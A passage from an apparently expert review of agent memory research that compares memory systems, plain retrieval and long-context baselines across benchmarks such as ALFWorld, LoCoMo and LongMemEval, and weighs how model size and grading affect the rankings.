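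The most likely reason is a difference in software. Chen and colleagues found gaps between AMA-Agent's released code and the system Zhao and colleagues described in their paper, and adapted the code to match the description. The adapted version may lack something that mattered. There is a hint of this in the recoverability test, where only 83 per cent of answers were recoverable. Nearly all of them should have been, because Zhao and colleagues' AMA-Agent can run a program over the original log.

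Grading may also contribute, because Chen and colleagues use a strict judge. Plain reading with Qwen3-32B scores between 49 and 55 per cent in every domain on AMA-Bench's own leaderboard but between 27 and 44 per cent in the rerun, so something lowered scores for both plain reading and AMA-Agent. A strict judge alone wouldn't explain why AMA-Agent's scores fell further, unless its answers were vaguer.

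Neither study settles which method is better, because both methods' scores vary so much between laboratories. Running Zhao and colleagues' original code, with its program search, under both judges would show how much of the reversal comes from the adaptation.

### Acting, and a sheet of expert rules

Differences between memory systems mostly disappear when the agent has to act. Chen and colleagues tested memory systems on 60 ALFWorld tasks and 30 tasks from each of MemoryArena's shopping and travel domains. On ALFWorld, the best and worst methods are 15 percentage points apart, a difference of only nine tasks. No memory system beat the baseline's 46.7 per cent.

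Travel planning is an exception. In Chen and colleagues' results, long context comes last there with 12.8 per cent, while the others score 14.4 to 18.8. In MemoryArena's own results with GPT-5-mini, reading the whole history did slightly better than every retrieval or memory system. The two sets of results don't measure quite the same thing, because Chen and colleagues corrected the travel score and built their own approximation of MemoryArena's environment. They had to build one because the release contained only the data.

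Researchers wrote an ideal memory by hand to find out what was limiting the ALFWorld agent, a small model (Qwen2.5-7B). They worked out the rules for winning these games from a few expert runs and added them to the agent's instructions as a single sheet.

| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No memory system | 46.7% |
| Best memory system | 43.3% |
| Expert rule sheet | 71.7% |
| Model retrained on the task, no rule sheet | 86.7% |

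The agent failed 32 tasks without the sheet and 17 with it. In each of the 32, it wandered until it ran out of its 50 steps. The sheet gave general instructions, whereas the memory systems had stored what happened in particular episodes. In the 17 failures with the sheet, the right action depended on the current situation, such as which cupboards were open, and no fixed rule covered every case.

The sheet is a text memory, and it closed 25 of the 40 points between the untrained agent and the retrained one. The memory systems failed largely because they stored the wrong things. Chen and colleagues conclude that the agent's skill, not its memory, limits its success on such tasks, which understates how much the sheet helped. ReMem's large gains on ALFWorld with Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggest that a stronger model may manage better by itself.

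These results seem to conflict with AMA-Bench's correlations of 0.96 and 0.98 between question scores and task success. Chen and colleagues' table allows a similar comparison because AMA-Bench's household logs come from ALFWorld. Across their ten methods, scores on the household logs have a correlation of only 0.17 with success on ALFWorld tasks.

Some of the difference must come from noise and some from the change of model, since Qwen3-32B answered the questions and Qwen2.5-7B did the tasks. The agents also seem to have used memory for different purposes. Zhao and colleagues' agents used it to keep track of the current task, much as the questions require. The ALFWorld agents needed general know-how from earlier episodes, and a question about what happened at step 41 doesn't test that.

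### Graphs and strategies under three models

In August 2026, Huang and colleagues tested eleven forms of memory with each of three open models, keeping the rest of the agent fixed. GPT-4o mini wrote all the memories, so differences between the three models can't come from the quality of the memories. This table shows four of the forms and two baselines. Each cell gives results for Qwen3-8B, a compressed Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 26B, in that order.

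| Memory | LoCoMo | ALFWorld | Hard coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.7 / 22.4 / 7.5 | 8.1 / 17.6 / 14.2 |
| Whole history in the prompt | 59 / 67 / 69 | – | – |
| BM25 | 47 / 49 / 56 | 6.7 / 21.6 / 9.7 | 10.1 / 19.6 / 19.6 |
| Embeddings | 56 / 58 / 57 | 5.2 / 27.6 / 10.4 | 9.5 / 18.2 / 18.2 |
| Graph | 65 / 68 / 72 | 9.0 / 23.1 / 4.5 | 15.5 / 16.2 / 20.9 |
| Strategies from past attempts | – | 7.5 / 32.1 / 8.2 | 12.2 / 17.6 / 16.9 |

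Which memory design leads depends on the model as well as the benchmark. The graph leads on LoCoMo with all three models, but strategies, which come from the ReasoningBank method, lead on ALFWorld with Qwen3-32B. Huang and colleagues present this as a reversal between two kinds of work, which is true for Qwen3-32B but not in general. With Gemma, strategies score only 0.7 points above no memory on ALFWorld, a difference of one task in 134. The graph also leads on coding with two of the three models.

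ReasoningBank did badly on MemoryArena but well on ALFWorld. The ALFWorld result is unsurprising, because many tasks there follow the same few procedures. Like Chen and colleagues' rule sheet, this result suggests that general instructions help more on such tasks than records of episodes do.

The two studies differ on how hard ALFWorld is. Chen and colleagues switched to a 7B model because Qwen3-32B solved most episodes easily, but in Huang and colleagues' set-up, the compressed Qwen3-32B completed only 22.4 per cent of episodes when it had no memory. Chen and colleagues tuned their prompts to the task, which probably explains much of the difference. Without such tuning, a memory of strategies can look valuable because it supplies instructions that a better prompt would have contained.

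#### How much to retrieve

Retrieving more text also improved results on LoCoMo but lowered success on ALFWorld. On LoCoMo, every method for which Huang and colleagues varied the number of retrieved items did better with 20 than with one. On ALFWorld, success with strategies fell about seven points when the number rose from one to five, and both plain search methods dropped below the result with no memory.

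Huang and colleagues attribute this to attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the prompt influences the next word. As they retrieved more text, the model's attention shifted from the current situation to that text. This does no harm when answering a chat question, because the answer is in the retrieved text, but an acting agent has to attend to its current situation.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. On ALFWorld, the share of attention on the current situation fell only from 0.19 to 0.17. Attention was also measured in a different model (Qwen3-8B) from the one whose ALFWorld success dropped (Qwen3-32B).

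#### How long the history is

The ranking of memory designs can change with history length within a single benchmark. On MemoryAgentBench's questions about conflicting facts, a memory that groups experiences into skills scored 0.32 on a 6K-token history and 0.51 on a 262K-token one, but its time per question rose from about one second to 98 seconds. The score for putting the whole history in the prompt also rose, from 0.27 to 0.48, because the longest history didn't fit and the program cut the oldest text, which contained the outdated facts.

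### Plain retrieval as the missing baseline

Chen and colleagues compare each memory system with long context and agentic search, but not with plain RAG. Two studies from October 2026 suggest this is a serious gap. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) tests eleven memory systems with three models on LongMemEval-S and two benchmarks that demand more inference, PersonaMem-v2 and MINT-Eval, and reports that 90 of the 99 results fall below plain RAG over the raw history.

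That count uses a version of RAG that searches twice. Compared with the usual single-search version, 22 of the reported results score higher than RAG, 2 tie with it and 75 score lower. RAG still wins most comparisons, but fewer than the headline count suggests.

The results again depend on the benchmark. No system beat the two-search version on LongMemEval-S with any model, but nine results beat it on the other two benchmarks. With GPT-5.6 Luna answering, PlugMem ranked second to last of the eleven systems on LongMemEval-S and second on MINT-Eval. It scored 70 per cent on LongMemEval-S, 20 points below RAG, and 37.8 on MINT-Eval, 3.3 points above RAG.

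He and colleagues also found that information can survive in memory and still be hard to find, the same retrieval failure that Chen and colleagues found outside chats. LightMem and the graph system MAGMA did almost as well when given the right notes as when given the original chat turns, but much worse when they had to find those notes themselves. The systems had split one piece of evidence over several notes, mixed it with unrelated material, or reworded it so that it no longer resembled the question.

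*Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* reaches much the same conclusion with different systems. Plain retrieval came first in six of seven combinations of benchmark and model, including some on LoCoMo, LongMemEval and MemoryAgentBench. In those six, it led the best agentic memory by 0.13 to 5.53 points. A lead of 0.13 points is a tie, but even a tie counts against agentic memory because it costs far more to run.

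*Anatomy of Agentic Memory (2026)* suggests that chat benchmarks make simple methods look better than they are because many of these benchmarks are small compared with modern context windows, which leaves little room for a complicated memory to do better.

### Rules that the request doesn't mention

*RAG in a Trenchcoat* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) tested the same suspicion in November with a deliberately simple memory called BRIDGE. It writes one note for each block of conversation, keeps the raw text, searches by both words and meaning, and shows the results in chronological order. On LongMemEval-S, with GPT-4o answering, BRIDGE scored 1.4 points below the best published system, a difference well within the margin of error.

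On BEAM, with GPT-4.1 nano, BRIDGE scored 0.370 and Tavakoli and colleagues' LIGHT scored 0.345. The two teams scored event ordering, one of the ten question types, differently. Without it, LIGHT ranks higher, with 0.375 to BRIDGE's 0.360.

Liu and colleagues then wrote tests in which the request never mentions the memory it depends on. In one, a user remarks in passing that every public endpoint of a web service must limit how often people can call it. Several sessions later, the user asks for a new password-reset endpoint. The system passes if it adds the limit without a reminder. In other tests, nobody states the rule, and the system has to learn a coding style or a procedure from examples. Each test has 20 scenarios, and the figures are pass rates.

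| Test | Mem0 | LangMem | Graphiti | BRIDGE | Strong model with full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a stated rule | 40 | 80 | 70 | 35 | 90 |
| Respect a stated ban | 75 | 90 | 65 | 55 | 95 |
| Follow a coding style shown by example | 46 | 47 | 76 | 81 | 95 |
| Follow a procedure shown by example | 50 | 55 | 49 | 88 | 84 |
| Keep applying a rule over five turns | 55 | 75 | 70 | 40 | 95 |

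LangMem stores separate facts, so a rule gets its own entry, but LangMem can't extract a style that nobody has put into words. BRIDGE's notes describe a whole stretch of work and preserve such a style, but they include a rule only as one remark among many.

BRIDGE had retrieved the rule in all 20 scenarios. When Liu and colleagues added a step that copies standing rules from the retrieved notes to the top of the prompt, the pass rate rose from 53 to 95 per cent. A step that only summarised the notes lowered it from 53 to 40 per cent. MERIT's agents also received the right fact and often failed to act on it, so a better search would have changed very little in either study.

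The exact percentages are unreliable, since BRIDGE scored 35 per cent on stated rules in one run and 53 per cent in another with no change to the system. The direction of the results is more reliable, because it held when Liu and colleagues replaced the answering model with Llama 3.3 70B and with Qwen2.5-7B. However, LangMem's advantage disappeared when they surrounded the rule with sessions on similar topics.

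### Where model size comes in

Most of this evidence comes from fairly small open models. Chen and colleagues used 4B, 7B and 32B models, and Huang and colleagues 8B, 26B and 32B. He and colleagues used 4B and 27B models and one newer commercial model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Liu and colleagues mostly used older or cheaper commercial models on the standard benchmarks. None of these comparisons shows how the designs would rank with the strongest models of late 2026.

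Model size affects the ranking. When Chen and colleagues reran the tests with the smaller Qwen3-4B, long context fell from 26.9 to 8.9 per cent on the household logs and PlugMem fell from 25.0 to 5.6, while DCI-Lite stayed first with 22.8. MemRL rose from 47.5 to 62.0 on LoCoMo, perhaps because the smaller model answered without extended reasoning. Chen and colleagues expect agentic search to gain more as models improve, since a better model writes better searches. Codex's strong results on LongMemEval-V2 fit that prediction.

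DCI-Lite's last place on LoCoMo may therefore be partly due to weaknesses of Qwen3-32B and of searching with grep alone. Letta's agent scored 74 per cent on LoCoMo with GPT-4o mini, but it could also search by meaning. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Subbiah, 2026) compared grep with search by meaning, using embeddings, on 116 LongMemEval questions. It tested coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex and found that grep was generally more accurate. The scores also depended strongly on which program ran the model, even with identical chats, so different "agentic search" methods can perform very differently.

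Training can help a small model search. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3.5-9B to work with a summary, a complete plain-text log and a search tool. The trained model scored 95 to 97 per cent on ContextBench, a recall test that suits a lossless log particularly well, while methods that discard text scored at most 21 per cent. On research sessions with several questions, its lead over a trained summariser was smaller, at 8.8 points.

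Chen and colleagues designed AutoMEM to combine the advantages of both approaches. At each step, the model chooses among searching the raw text, reading a record, passing on a short history in full, and querying an index built from LightMem's summaries. A judge then checks whether the evidence is sufficient and, if not, identifies what is missing. AutoMEM scores 67.3 per cent on LoCoMo, 22.3 points above DCI-Lite, and has the best average rank of all the methods.

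However, its lead over Mem-T on LoCoMo is less than two questions out of 200, and its designers had already seen how the other methods did on these benchmarks. It also uses about 25,000 tokens per LoCoMo question, more than the 20,000 needed to read the whole conversation. A version that searches only once uses 6,900 tokens, plus 5,500 for each question's share of building the index. It scores 63.5, still 2 points above reading the whole conversation, and is probably the more practical design.

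Kumar (2026) makes the boldest claim for agentic search in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, a post on the blog of the company Hatchery. Kumar reports that an agent that queries its own event log matches or beats specialised systems on all major memory benchmarks, that its advantage grows with stronger models, and that tidying the memory offline brings strong models no further gain. These results need checking before they can serve as evidence. A convincing check would give every system the same answering model and judge, include plain RAG and the whole history as baselines, count the tokens used in each search, and include tasks in which the agent has to act.
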